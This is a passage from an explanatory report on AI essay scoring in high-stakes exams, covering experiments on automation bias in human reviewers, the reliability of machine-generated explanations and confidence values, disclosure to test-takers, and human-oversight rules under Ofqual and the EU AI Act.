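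There are good reasons not to rely on this explanation. Teachers rated ability after scoring, and someone who has just let a 5 stand has a motive to think well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with their own averages, because it says the AI label raised perceived ability when scores were harsh, yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Both statements can't be right unless the statistical adjustments reverse the difference in ratings. The evidence for the effect of the label itself is stronger because the labels were randomly assigned.

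The label effect in the harsh version was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities specialists and those who considered themselves good with technology, but not among their counterparts. Since some of the intervals overlap, this is weak evidence that the groups differ, and it does not suggest that technically confident staff will make better reviewers.

### How far the result applies to exams

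The teachers judged an invented case in a survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes. No student's future depended on their answers, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The teachers were experienced but had not trained as raters for a particular exam, and nobody was checking their work with seeded responses. Trained raters under supervision might well do better.

The task was also much easier than reviewing an essay. The list of correct and incorrect parts made the fair score obvious, whereas an essay reviewer has to work out whether a score of 2 is wrong. Fatigue and a queue of several hundred scripts could make that harder. The experiment shows that people may leave an error even when it is easy to see, but its figures can't predict how many errors an exam's reviewers would leave.

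The experiment's public registration is another reason for caution. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) describes two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label, but mentions no division into harsh and lenient errors. The main finding depends on that division, so it needs to be replicated.

Two further trials should help, although neither registry entry contained results when last updated. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to give about 1,500 teachers either no suggestion, an AI score, or an AI score with an explanation, with some of the suggestions wrong. The group without a suggestion would allow a direct measure of how much the AI's score changes the teachers' scores. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have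 3,000 teachers score real students' handwritten work. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant built to be either fair or harsh. The students' names would vary at random, so the trial could also show whether the AI reduces teachers' biases or adds to them.

### Evaluators who scored first

The Greek teachers saw the suggested score before giving their own. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, studied reviewers who gave their own score first. A non-profit in Ghana was choosing graduates to teach in rural schools, and its evaluators used a rubric to score applicants' answers to six essay questions from 1 to 5. For some applications, the evaluator entered a score, saw GPT-4's score for the same answer, and then entered a final score. The applicants were real, and their totals decided who got an interview.

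These evaluators usually did not defer to GPT-4. When its score differed from theirs, they changed their own in only 28.5% of cases, usually by about a point, and their final score still differed from GPT-4's in 80.6% of cases. Seeing GPT-4's scores raised their rate of agreement with it from 36% to about 48%.

The raters in Ghana were far more willing to lower their scores than to raise them. They revised 62% of their scores that were higher than GPT-4's, but only 23% of those that were lower. As in the Greek study, they gave more weight to a machine's severity than to its generosity. In Ghana, though, GPT-4 was the more generous scorer in 87% of disagreements. A low score from a lenient scorer is surprising, so it was reasonable for raters to take a second look.

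The evaluators' independence did not obviously help the organisation. When evaluators screened applications alone, the organisation eventually hired 14.9% of all applicants in that group, counting those rejected before interview. The hiring rate was 10.9 percentage points higher when GPT-4 screened alone. It was only 1.9 points higher when evaluators saw GPT-4's scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Interviewers did not know which method had selected an applicant. Evaluators took 13–17% longer when they reviewed GPT-4's scores.

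Part of GPT-4's advantage came from sending many more applicants to interview, which helped because the organisation leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates. Generous scoring would not be an advantage in an exam. But GPT-4's scores also predicted interview results better than the evaluators' first scores did, which generosity can't explain. Reviewers who stick to their own judgement therefore lose the benefit of a good engine, even though they are protected from a bad one.

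Evaluators may have had reasons besides distrust of machines for overriding GPT-4. Many applicants had used a language model to write their answers, and evaluators rejected GPT-4's score about 7 percentage points more often for those answers. The rubric didn't tell them to penalise such writing, so they may have been applying a standard of their own that GPT-4 didn't use.

### Indirect evidence from pathology

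Pathologists sometimes estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 experts do this for 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The evidence is indirect for exams because tumour cells can be counted. One similarity is that the estimate, like an exam score, is compared with a cut-off. A common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

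In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, experts who had been right alone followed wrong advice, while in 29, experts who had been wrong alone followed correct advice. Yet the AI reduced the average error from roughly 14 percentage points to 12. An exam body that measured average error and pass decisions separately could likewise find that AI advice reduces the average error but spoils more pass decisions than it corrects.

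Some of those changes would have happened anyway. People who estimate the same image twice don't give the same number both times, and no group repeated the task without the AI. The study is more convincing on anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. The AI's figure influenced the experts' final estimates even when it was poor, although less strongly.

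### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers can leave a wrong score in place or spoil a right one. Let e be the share of the engine's scores that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct scores that they spoil. Review removes ec errors and adds (1 − e)f, so the error rate afterwards is

e − ec + (1 − e)f

and review lowers it only if

ec > (1 − e)f

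Suppose an engine scores 5% of 100,000 essays incorrectly, and paid reviewers check every essay, correcting half of the errors but wrongly changing 3% of the correct scores. They fix 2,500 of the 5,000 wrong scores but introduce 2,850 errors among the 95,000 correct ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%.

The better the engine, the more careful its reviewers have to be. If they always correct half of the errors, the largest share of correct scores they can spoil without making things worse is:

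| Engine's error rate | Largest tolerable share of correct scores spoiled |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 33% |

This strengthens the case for routing.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both kinds of mistake. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. In one table, the figure was correct but recognising that took specialist knowledge, and 79% of workers marked it as wrong.

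These workers weren't experts, so the percentages don't transfer to exam raters. But c and f probably depend on the type of error as well as the reviewer. A person may easily notice that a 300-word essay has a zero but be unable to tell whether a 3 for organisation should be a 4.

An exam body can find out whether review is helping without knowing e, c and f separately. Leaving aside changes from one wrong score to another, every change a reviewer makes either fixes an error or creates one, so review lowers the error rate only if most changes are fixes. In the example, 2,500 of 5,350 changes (47%) were fixes. To check its own reviewers, the exam body can take a random sample of essays whose scores were changed and have a panel of senior raters score them without seeing the old or new scores. If the panel mostly supports the original scores, review is raising the error rate.

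The formula counts every error equally, although some matter more. If each of the 2,500 fixes removed a 2-point error and each of the 2,850 spoiled scores was off by only 1 point, review would reduce the total error by 2,150 points even though it increased the number of wrong scores. An exam body that cared mainly about wrongful fails could instead count only changes that cross the pass mark. Some essays have more than one defensible score, and a panel should treat a change between two of them as neither a fix nor an error.

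### Remedies and their evidence

Having raters score before they see the engine's score should prevent anchoring, because the engine can't influence a judgement they have already recorded. Most evaluators in Ghana kept their first score after seeing GPT-4's. But no group there saw GPT-4's score before giving their own, so the experiment can't show how much the order mattered. Evaluators who knew that GPT-4's score was coming spent about 10% less time on their first reading. Blind double scoring, in which raters never see the engine's score, avoids this but removes most of the saving that review was supposed to bring.

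If reviewers must see the engine's scores, the exam board can plant some wrong ones. Beck and colleagues suggest placing such checks throughout a task, but they did not test the idea, so it is unknown whether it keeps people alert. The checks would at least let the board estimate c, the share of wrong scores that reviewers catch. With 200 planted errors, an estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Boards that already seed answers to check examiners have most of the system in place. They would need to use archived answers, so that no current student could receive a planted score.

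Planted errors might also reduce complacency by making errors more common. If 1% of the engine's scores are wrong, a reviewer sees an error about once in 100 essays. Planting wrong scores on another 5% or so would raise that to about one in 17. None of the experiments described here tested complacency. The Greek teachers scored one exercise each, the online workers checked ten tables and the pathologists saw 20 images, while an exam reviewer may face hundreds of scripts in a week.

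The evidence on whether more time per response improves review is mixed. Under a ten-second limit, the pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight (0.48, compared with 0.41 without the limit). Wrong advice led them to abandon the same number of correct judgements with or without the limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when time was short. Among the online workers, time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also changed more correct figures to wrong ones. Time records are probably more useful for catching reviewers who have not read the response, such as someone who approves a 300-word essay in five seconds.

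Warnings are easy to give, and there is some evidence that they help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's biases. In one experiment, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI made errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been told. But a rater who knows that a system makes errors may still fail to recognise one in a particular essay. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, says in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." Her team is developing a training programme to show teachers how their judgement is likely to go wrong. Until somebody tests such a programme on exam raters, an exam body can't assume that trained reviewers are immune to automation bias. More experienced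 pathologists did rely on the AI less, but the researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so it may not have been the cause.

Explanations could help reviewers see where an engine went wrong, or they could make a wrong score more persuasive. For half of the assisted applications in Ghana, GPT-4 also gave reasons for its score. Evaluators then followed it more often, but only for answers that applicants had written without a language model. This shows that reasons can increase agreement, but not whether they help people tell good scores from bad ones. The pathologists also saw explanations of the AI's estimate, with the cells it had detected marked, and still moved towards poor estimates.

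The effort of making a change matters too. Beck and colleagues required some workers to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those workers flagged fewer figures, missed more real errors and wrongly changed fewer correct figures, with little overall effect on accuracy. However, more than half of the figures used to judge them were wrong. In an exam where 95% of the engine's scores are right, a one-point rise in the percentage of correct scores that reviewers spoil (f) matters 19 times as much as a one-point rise in the percentage of wrong scores they correct (c). Asking reviewers to justify a change could therefore improve results with an accurate engine, unless it discouraged far more good corrections than bad ones. In the same study, offering a bonus to the best tenth of workers did not improve performance.

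Another way to protect correct scores is to have a second rater score any essay whose score a reviewer wants to change, without seeing the engine's score or the reviewer's. In the example with 100,000 essays, this would take 5,350 extra readings. Suppose the second rater supports 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, and the engine's score stands otherwise. The exam body would then fix 2,250 errors and create 570, lowering the error rate to about 3.3%. Nobody in these experiments tried this, and second raters might support more than 20% of the bad changes on essays where a score one point higher or lower is also defensible. It also wouldn't correct the 2,500 wrong scores that the first reviewers never questioned.

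## What users assume about automated scores

People other than reviewers also act on an engine's score, and an engine that scores essays well can still do harm if a user believes something false about it. Suppose a student gets a 3, the score that a panel of senior examiners would also have given, along with a computer-generated comment that the essay needs more examples. She assumes the comment explains how the engine reached the score, so she pays for a resit and spends a month practising examples. She gets another 3, because weak grammar had kept her score down. The engine scored her correctly both times, but her assumption about the comment was false.

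| User | What they must decide | A belief that could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Whether to keep or change the engine's score | "It's 95% sure, so I can skip this one" |
| Exam board | Whether to buy an engine, and how much human scoring to pay for | "Another exam has already approved it" |
| Teacher | Whether to request a rescore, and what to teach next | "The comments show what cost my class points" |
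| Student | How to prepare, and whether to resit or appeal | "Somebody has read my essay" |
| University | Which tests to accept, and the minimum score for each | "It agrees with examiners, so this applicant's score is right" |
| Visa office | Whether an applicant meets the language requirement | "The same answer would always get this score" |

### "The machine reads as a person does"

An engine can match examiners' scores without reaching them in the same way. Williamson illustrates the general point with a study in which a model found correct routes through New York without forming a valid map of the streets. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers added detours. She also cites a 2023 finding by Lottridge and colleagues that engines built on BERT were more likely than an older kind of engine to give undeserved credit to shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex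 language. Newer models may do better, but an exam board would have to test that.

A person who reads to the end of an essay will notice if the last paragraph withdraws a claim made in the first. Williamson points out that, without further evidence, nobody could know whether a neural network had based its score on only the first half of an answer. An exam board can test this by replacing the second half of a few hundred essays with much weaker writing and scoring them again. If the scores barely change, students who save their best argument for the end are losing points.

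An engine's scores can be useful even though it doesn't read like a person. The makers of AcaWriter, a classroom writing tool, tell students that it "does not really understand your writing the way people do". That warning is sensible for feedback, which students are free to ignore, but a student who applied it to an exam might dismiss a score that predicts an examiner's judgement quite well.

### "The same answer always gets the same score"

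A fixed formula gives the same essay the same score every time, but a language model may not, even with its randomness setting turned down. Williamson cites a study by Tate and colleagues in which turning down this setting made scores more variable for some models and groups of students.

The assumption can distort appeals. Suppose a model gives an essay a 3 in 80% of runs and a 4 in the other 20%. If the exam body handles appeals by running the model again, one in five students who first got a 3 will gain a point, although nobody has corrected anything. A stable model repeats its errors, so running it five times on the same essay is no more informative than running it once. A teacher who gets a 3 each time could still take this as confirmation of the score.

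Human graders can also be inconsistent. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and software grade legal exam answers, cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Agreement between a single professor's grades and the others' was only 0.58, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

### "A high agreement rate means my score is right"

An agreement rate is an average, and the chance that a rater would confirm a particular score may be higher or lower. In the earlier example of 100 essays, the engine and the rater agreed on 70%. The rater agreed with 20 of the engine's 25 ones and 20 of its 25 threes, but with only 30 of its 50 twos. A student with a 2 from the engine therefore had a 60% chance of getting the same score from the rater and a 20% chance of getting the 3 that a university might require.

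The rate can be even less informative for unusual test-takers. IELTS tells universities that an engine may score people inaccurately if its training data included few or no people like them. Before setting a minimum score, a university should therefore ask how often the engine and the raters disagree about whether someone reaches it, overall and for the groups it recruits from.

### "Stated confidence is the chance of being correct"

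Williamson explains that the probability a language model assigns to the next word or number reflects how likely the text is to continue that way, not how likely the statement is to be true. Developers can also have a model describe its confidence or evaluate several answers, but the results are not always reliable.

Confidence values are well calibrated if, of the scores given 95% confidence, about 95% are correct. Suppose an engine reports 95% confidence in its scores for 1,000 essays, but a panel of senior examiners would support only 780 of those scores. A rater who skips these essays expects to miss 50 wrong scores but misses 220. The exam board could prevent this misunderstanding by checking the confidence values against archived essays and showing raters the observed figure, 78%. It would also have to explain what "correct" means, because an engine may estimate its chance of matching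 one rater, which is different from its chance of being right.

### "The written reasons show how the engine reached the score"

Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads Ofqual, believes students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Knowing the reason helps a student decide whether to challenge a result. Ofqual warns that if explanations for marks are unreliable or unavailable, "the fundamental contract of assessment breaks down".

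An explanation can justify a score of 3 by showing that the answer fits the rubric's description of a 3, or it can describe what caused the engine to give that score. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the cause, and plausible if people find it convincing. Language models easily produce plausible explanations, which users may then assume are faithful.

Saliency maps are meant to show the cause of a score by highlighting the parts of an answer that most affected it. One common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among its contributors. Suppose an answer has two sentences, A and B, and the engine gives 1 to a blank page, 2 to A alone, 3 to B alone and 5 to both. Adding A raises the score by 1 if the page is blank and by 2 if B is already there, so A's share is the average, 1.5. B's share is 2.5. Together they account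 for the 4 points between the blank page and the full answer. An answer with 20 sentences has more than a million possible combinations of sentences, so in practice the software has to estimate the shares.

*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) notes that such a map can reveal a model's over-reliance on demographic or culturally loaded terms. But a map can't highlight what a student left out, so it is little help to someone who lost a point for not giving a counterargument. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) points out that different mapping methods can give completely different results for the same model. One map might lead a student to revise her introduction, while another map of the same essay might lead her to revise the conclusion.

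In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested both SHAP and language models' own accounts by deleting text. If a sentence influenced a score, deleting it should change the score. They used transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, which experts had scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Nine prompted language models scored 1,230 extracts and, in a separate step, listed ten sentences as the most influential. The researchers also fine-tuned eight smaller models and used SHAP to rank sentences by their influence on those models' scores.

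The ten sentences a language model listed and SHAP's ten had only one or two in common on average. Deleting the model's sentences usually changed its score only slightly, while deleting SHAP's top sentence often changed the score a lot, even for the language models. Bueno and colleagues conclude that language models' reasons are currently unreliable as faithful justifications for scores.

Their evidence points that way but is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The largest average shift in the comparison came from deleting the sentences that one language model, Qwen 3 235B, had listed for itself. The fine-tuned models were hardly more accurate than giving every extract the same typical score, so the SHAP explanations were of engines that no exam should use. The language models also listed sentence numbers rather than writing out their reasons, and the extracts came from lesson transcripts,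 not essays.

Scores for separate criteria, such as 3 for grammar and 4 for vocabulary, are another kind of explanation. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested whether 25 small language models judged such criteria separately, using answers from BESTEP, an English test for Taiwanese college students. Another model damaged strong answers in one respect at a time, for example by adding grammatical errors without changing the spelling, and two trained raters checked every result. The researchers compared a scoring model's internal activity on the original and damaged versions to find a pattern for each criterion, then added these patterns to the model's activity while it scored damaged answers.

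If a model judged grammar separately, adding the grammar pattern should have raised the score of an answer with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary pattern. Across all criteria, the matching pattern raised scores by only 0.007 points more than non-matching patterns did, less than 2% of its effect. The result was similar in the seven models whose scores agreed best with raters'.

None of these models had been tuned to follow instructions or score essays, and their scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores, so scoring engines in actual use may behave differently. Human raters also let their overall impression of an essay influence their score for each criterion, and the models' scores may show the same pattern. Even so, a teacher who sees a 3 for grammar and a 4 for vocabulary should not assume that the two scores came from separate judgements.

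Reasons can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The published percentages imply these acceptance rates:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
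|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 54% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 57% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. They also claim that one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet that share was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. The two-sided explanation would still be easy to try in an exam. A reviewer could see the case for a 3 next to the case for a 4, and would have to go back to the essay to choose between them.

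People's explanations of their own judgements can be wrong too. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) mentions errors of reconstruction and distorted memory. Some philosophers therefore argue that critics hold AI to an unfairly high standard. Jocelyn Maclure replies, in Williamson's account, that institutions are designed to compensate for the limits of individual reasoning. An examiner's stated reasons may be a rationalisation, but her training and the checks on her scoring don't depend on them. A scoring engine needs equally good checks, which a fluent written explanation can't provide.

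A generated reason can still be useful as a justification. If the stated reason for a score of 1 out of 2 is that the answer gives only one cause of a war, anyone can read the answer and check. But they can't tell from reading it whether the engine would have given the same content a 2 with better spelling. Staff can test what affected the score by rescoring edited copies. If the stated reason is a missing example, they can add an example to one copy and an irrelevant sentence of the same length to another. If both copies gain a point, the missing example was probably not the reason for the lower score.

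Some companies try to make scores easier to break down into components. According to Huang and colleagues, each rating from a language model on the Duolingo English Test affects only one component of the writing score, so the company can measure its influence on the total. This explains how the components are combined, but not how the model arrived at its rating. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from researchers at Pearson that splits writing scores into finer components. The automated scores for these components correlated only modestly with human scores, so a more detailed report could give a student less reliable advice.

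Comparing raters' reasons with a model's can also help exam boards improve their scoring. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) measured how similar the two were, to look for causes of inconsistent scores. If raters' reasons keep differing from a model's on one question, the rubric may be ambiguous, which is useful to know even if the model's stated reasons don't reflect how it reached its scores.

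### "Approval for one exam covers another"

Validity evidence applies to a particular exam and use, and an engine's performance can vary even between tasks in the same test. Huang and colleagues looked for traces of the human score inside their 25 models and found clear traces in all 25 for BESTEP's long essay, but in only nine for its shortest task.

A board that writes new questions every session may have to repeat some of the work of checking its scoring engine each time. Williamson cites advice from Schneider and colleagues to check an engine on the questions it will score, which requires human scores for those questions. They admit that this greatly reduces the benefit of automated scoring. A board that budgeted for an "approved" engine without these checks could save much less than expected.

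Universities face a similar problem when they treat two tests as interchangeable. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, compared the TOEFL with the Duolingo English Test and found that both provide evidence of general proficiency, but that the TOEFL's tasks are more academic. For example, TOEFL test-takers have to combine information from several texts. Cushing also argues that committing to automated scoring and question-writing limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can cover academic language. ETS, which owns the TOEFL, published the report, so it isn't a neutral source, but universities can check the comparison by looking at the tasks. A university that needs students who can write from sources can't establish that from an opinion essay, however accurately it is scored.

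### "A person has read every answer"

People mark exams in England, so students there have good reason to expect human marking. Williamson calls this a legitimate expectation, which can come from established practice as well as from an explicit promise. Elsewhere, students have to rely on what the exam body tells them.

Duolingo tells test-takers that automated models generate their scores, which are then "reviewed" as part of a scoring and certification process. A reader could take "reviewed" to mean that a person rereads every essay, or only that someone checks the test session for cheating. IELTS tells institutions that a hybrid of automation and human oversight is essential for now, and that many experts favour sending examiners the answers that the engine scores with low confidence. This is a description of good practice in general, so an applicant can't learn from it who scored a particular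 essay.

| Exam | What the exam body tells the public | What a student can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts school tests | In grades 3 to 8, people also score 10% of essays; in grade 10, they score every essay once | The chance that a person read the essay |
| Texas school tests | The engine scores first, and at least a quarter of answers go to people | A rough chance, but not whether a particular essay was among them |
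| TOEFL | An engine scores speaking and writing, and human ratings "provide oversight" | That an engine scored the answer, but not how likely a human reading was |
| Duolingo English Test | Automated models generate the scores, which are then "reviewed" | That software scored the answer, but not from this wording whether a person read it |

The difference matters to a student deciding whether to pay for a rescore. She has a stronger reason to request one if nobody has read her essay than if two people already have, because the rescore would be its first human reading rather than its third.

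### What people accept

British surveys have found more opposition than support for AI marking. In an older YouGov survey for Ofqual, 26% of respondents said they would be happy for AI to mark GCSE and A-level exams, Tes reported. The respondents included students, parents, teachers, universities and employers. Six in ten teachers and 58% of headteachers said they would not be happy.

A later survey found that 62% of UK adults opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework and 27% supported it, according to Education Business. Schools Week described the result simply as opposition to AI in marking, so readers could think the question was about exams. The two surveys asked different people about different tasks, so they can't show whether attitudes have changed. Neither shows what respondents thought the software would do, and someone might reject software as the only marker but accept it as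 a check on examiners' work.

Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that most of the roughly 1,300 Greek teachers in the experiment on harsh scores did not want to use AI for grading, although nearly half used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Many worried that a computer couldn't take account of a student's learning difficulties or family problems. This is a fair objection to AI in the classroom, but an exam rater usually knows nothing about a student's family either, and should not change a score because of it. Some opposition to automated scoring may therefore rest on a mistaken belief about how people score exams.

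These teachers' stated distrust also did not make them more careful, since they corrected harsh scores less when the scores were labeled as an AI's. An exam body that wants to know what its users believe should ask them factual questions. For example, it could ask test-takers how many people they think read their essay and compare the answers with the true number.

### What an exam body should disclose

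According to Williamson, assessment experts strongly agree that students should know when AI scores their work. An exam body can meet this duty of transparency even if nobody can explain the engine's individual scores. An article in Tes argues that a technically perfect marking system would still fail "the trust test" if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes.

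IELTS advises those who use scores to take care to understand how a test is marked. They can do that only if the exam body states what it claims for its scores and what it has not yet shown. A disclosure for an invented exam, the Harbour English Test, might read:

> Our software scores every essay. A trained examiner also scores about 30 in every 100, without seeing the software's score. We choose 10 of these at random and 20 because the software may have scored them wrongly. If an examiner scores your essay, you get the examiner's score. Otherwise, you get the software's score and no person reads your essay. Your results page shows which applies to you. Your score shows how well you can write a short opinion essay in English. We have not tested whether it predicts how well you will write long university assignments. In last year's random check, the software and an examiner gave the same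 score to 62 essays in 100, and were more than one point apart on 4 in 100. Software also writes the comments on your essay, which are there to help you practise and do not show how it reached your score. If you disagree with your score, you can ask an examiner to score your essay without seeing the first score. Harbour is responsible for every result, whether software or an examiner scored the essay.

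Universities and visa offices would need a longer version with error rates at each common minimum score, results for different groups, and the date the engine was last changed. Harbour should also have a few students read the short version and explain it back, to check whether they still think a person reads every essay.

### If students write for the engine

One objection is that telling students about the engine encourages them to write for it. The 2012 framework from which Texas took its limits warned that students are very likely to change their behaviour if they know software will score them. Williamson also quotes Bennett and Zhang's question about what happens to people's writing when they know the audience can't really understand it. A student might drop a joke or an unusual argument and write something long and safe.

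The risk is real, but secrecy is a poor defence against it. Coaching companies can compare thousands of essays with their scores and sell what they learn, so the students without that information would be those who can't afford coaching. Harbour's disclosure also gives little help to anyone trying to game the test, because it doesn't reveal which features raise a score or what makes the software send an essay to an examiner. An exam body can keep those details confidential. According to IELTS, engines that measure a broad range of features are also harder to game.

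Secrecy would also undermine the evidence for the engine. If students in a trial thought a person would score their essays, the results might not hold once students learned that software does the scoring. An exam body can measure this before launch by paying volunteers to write essays, with a bonus for high scores, and telling a random half that software will score them. The engine then scores all the essays, and so do human raters who don't know which half each essay came from. If the engine gives the informed half higher scores and the raters don't, knowing about the engine has helped students raise their scores without writing better, and the exam body should fix that before real candidates take the test.

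## Who must make the final decision

The provider of the fictional Harbour English Test accepts responsibility for every result, although no person decides the score for most of the essays. Ofqual would not allow this in England's school exams, while some testing companies consider it good practice. Both sides say they support human oversight, but the term covers at least four different jobs.

### Four jobs called oversight

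Suppose an engine gives an applicant's essay a 2, and she is sure it deserves a 4. Human oversight could mean that a person read and judged the essay, that someone had the power to override the score before she saw it, or that staff were monitoring the engine for faults. It could also mean that someone is responsible for explaining the score and correcting it if it is wrong.

An exam can have human judgment of each essay, the power to override scores, monitoring of the scoring engine, or accountability for results without having the others. Suppose an examiner gives an essay a 4, the engine gives it a 2, and software automatically averages the two and releases a 3. A person has judged the essay, but nobody could override the result. If the engine alone scores the essay, and a reviewer who can change any score approves the 2 without opening the essay, no person has judged it. Statisticians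 who check each day's average scores are monitoring the engine, but they may never learn that this essay exists. An exam body that publishes a supplier's scores without checking them is still accountable for them.

People also divide the work when they score exams without machines, but someone always reads each script. In England, an examiner judges the script, senior examiners monitor the examiner with seeded answers, and the exam board is responsible for the result.

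The hardest case to classify is a reviewer who approves scores without reading them. Williamson cites the legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai, who argues that software makes the decision whenever a person automatically puts its output into effect, for instance because an employer told them to. On that view, the engine decided the applicant's score, even though the exam body's records would show that a person approved it.

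### England's rule

Ofqual's rules for exam boards require a person to do the judging. *Section J*, which defines the rulebook's terms, describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using criteria to judge the level a student has reached, so software can't be an assessor. According to Ofqual's policy paper on AI (2024), the regulator wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that issue qualifications, in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker breaks the rules.

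*AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, extends the rule to schools and colleges that score their own students' assessments. The Welsh regulator, Qualifications Wales, takes a similar position in *Our updated position statement on artificial intelligence*, which warns that using AI as an assessor would probably breach the regulator's conditions.

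The policy paper gives two kinds of reason. The first is that Ofqual's rules require human judgement, which would remain true however accurate an engine became, unless Ofqual rewrote them, as it says it may. The second is a precautionary concern about bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency, which evidence about a particular engine could in principle overcome.

The word "sole" leaves some arrangements in doubt. Averaging an engine's score with an examiner's would give every student some human judgement. If an engine scored every essay and examiners re-marked a random 10%, the engine would be the only marker for nine students in ten, so an English board could hardly adopt that system. If a person reviewed every score, the answer would depend on whether the reviewer reads the essay, because the definition of an assessor includes people who review marking but requires them to make a judgement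 using the criteria. Williamson considers it an open question for the regulator what type of human involvement should be enough, and how much.

The rule also doesn't cover all software. Ofqual's paper uses a government definition of AI as adaptive and autonomous, and it excludes computer marking that follows fixed tables set by experts. The software behind the Cambridge English errors used no machine learning, so a ban on AI markers would not have prevented them. An essay-scoring formula whose weights came from a regression and then never change is somewhere between AI and fixed-table marking.

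Williamson's January 2026 paper adds reasons for keeping human examiners that have little to do with accuracy. Teachers who work as examiners take what they learn back to their classrooms. If engines replaced most of them, schools would lose that knowledge, and exam boards would have fewer people able to notice a faulty engine or take over from it. An engine trained on one year's scores would also keep applying that year's standards, whereas examiners adjust their scoring as ideas about what makes a good literature essay change.

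AI scoring also faces legal obstacles specific to England. Ofqual requires exam boards to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer, and a board using a neural network would need separate studies to show that it had done so. Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI scoring in high-stakes exams, but she accepts that there are principled arguments for it in the right conditions, with evidence from the particular exam.

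She supports using AI to train examiners and check their work. Sir Ian Bauckham of Ofqual told MPs that AI could detect unexpected patterns in an examiner's scoring (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*). For example, if an examiner's scores for a batch average 9 and an engine's average 12, a senior examiner could read ten of the scripts. The original examiner may be right, and no student's score changes unless a person decides it should. AI could also pick out unusual answers for an expert to read.

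Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the announcement carried in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Dyson (2026) reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Bauckham, in a speech prepared for the same month, acknowledged that AI can cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system but insisted that "we must remain in charge".

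### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require people to do the judging. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate learning outcomes or decide who gets into a school or university. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

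An exam body could probably meet these duties without anyone reading the applicant's essay before she received her 2, if trained staff were monitoring the engine and could reverse its scores. When people are identified remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for exam scores. Overseers must know about automation bias, but the experiments on reviewers give little assurance that knowing about it is enough to prevent it.

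Some scoring software may be exempt from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Article 6 exempts certain systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that detect departures from earlier human decisions without replacing them. An engine that only flags an examiner's unusual scores for a colleague to check might qualify, but one whose score counts towards the result almost certainly would not. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

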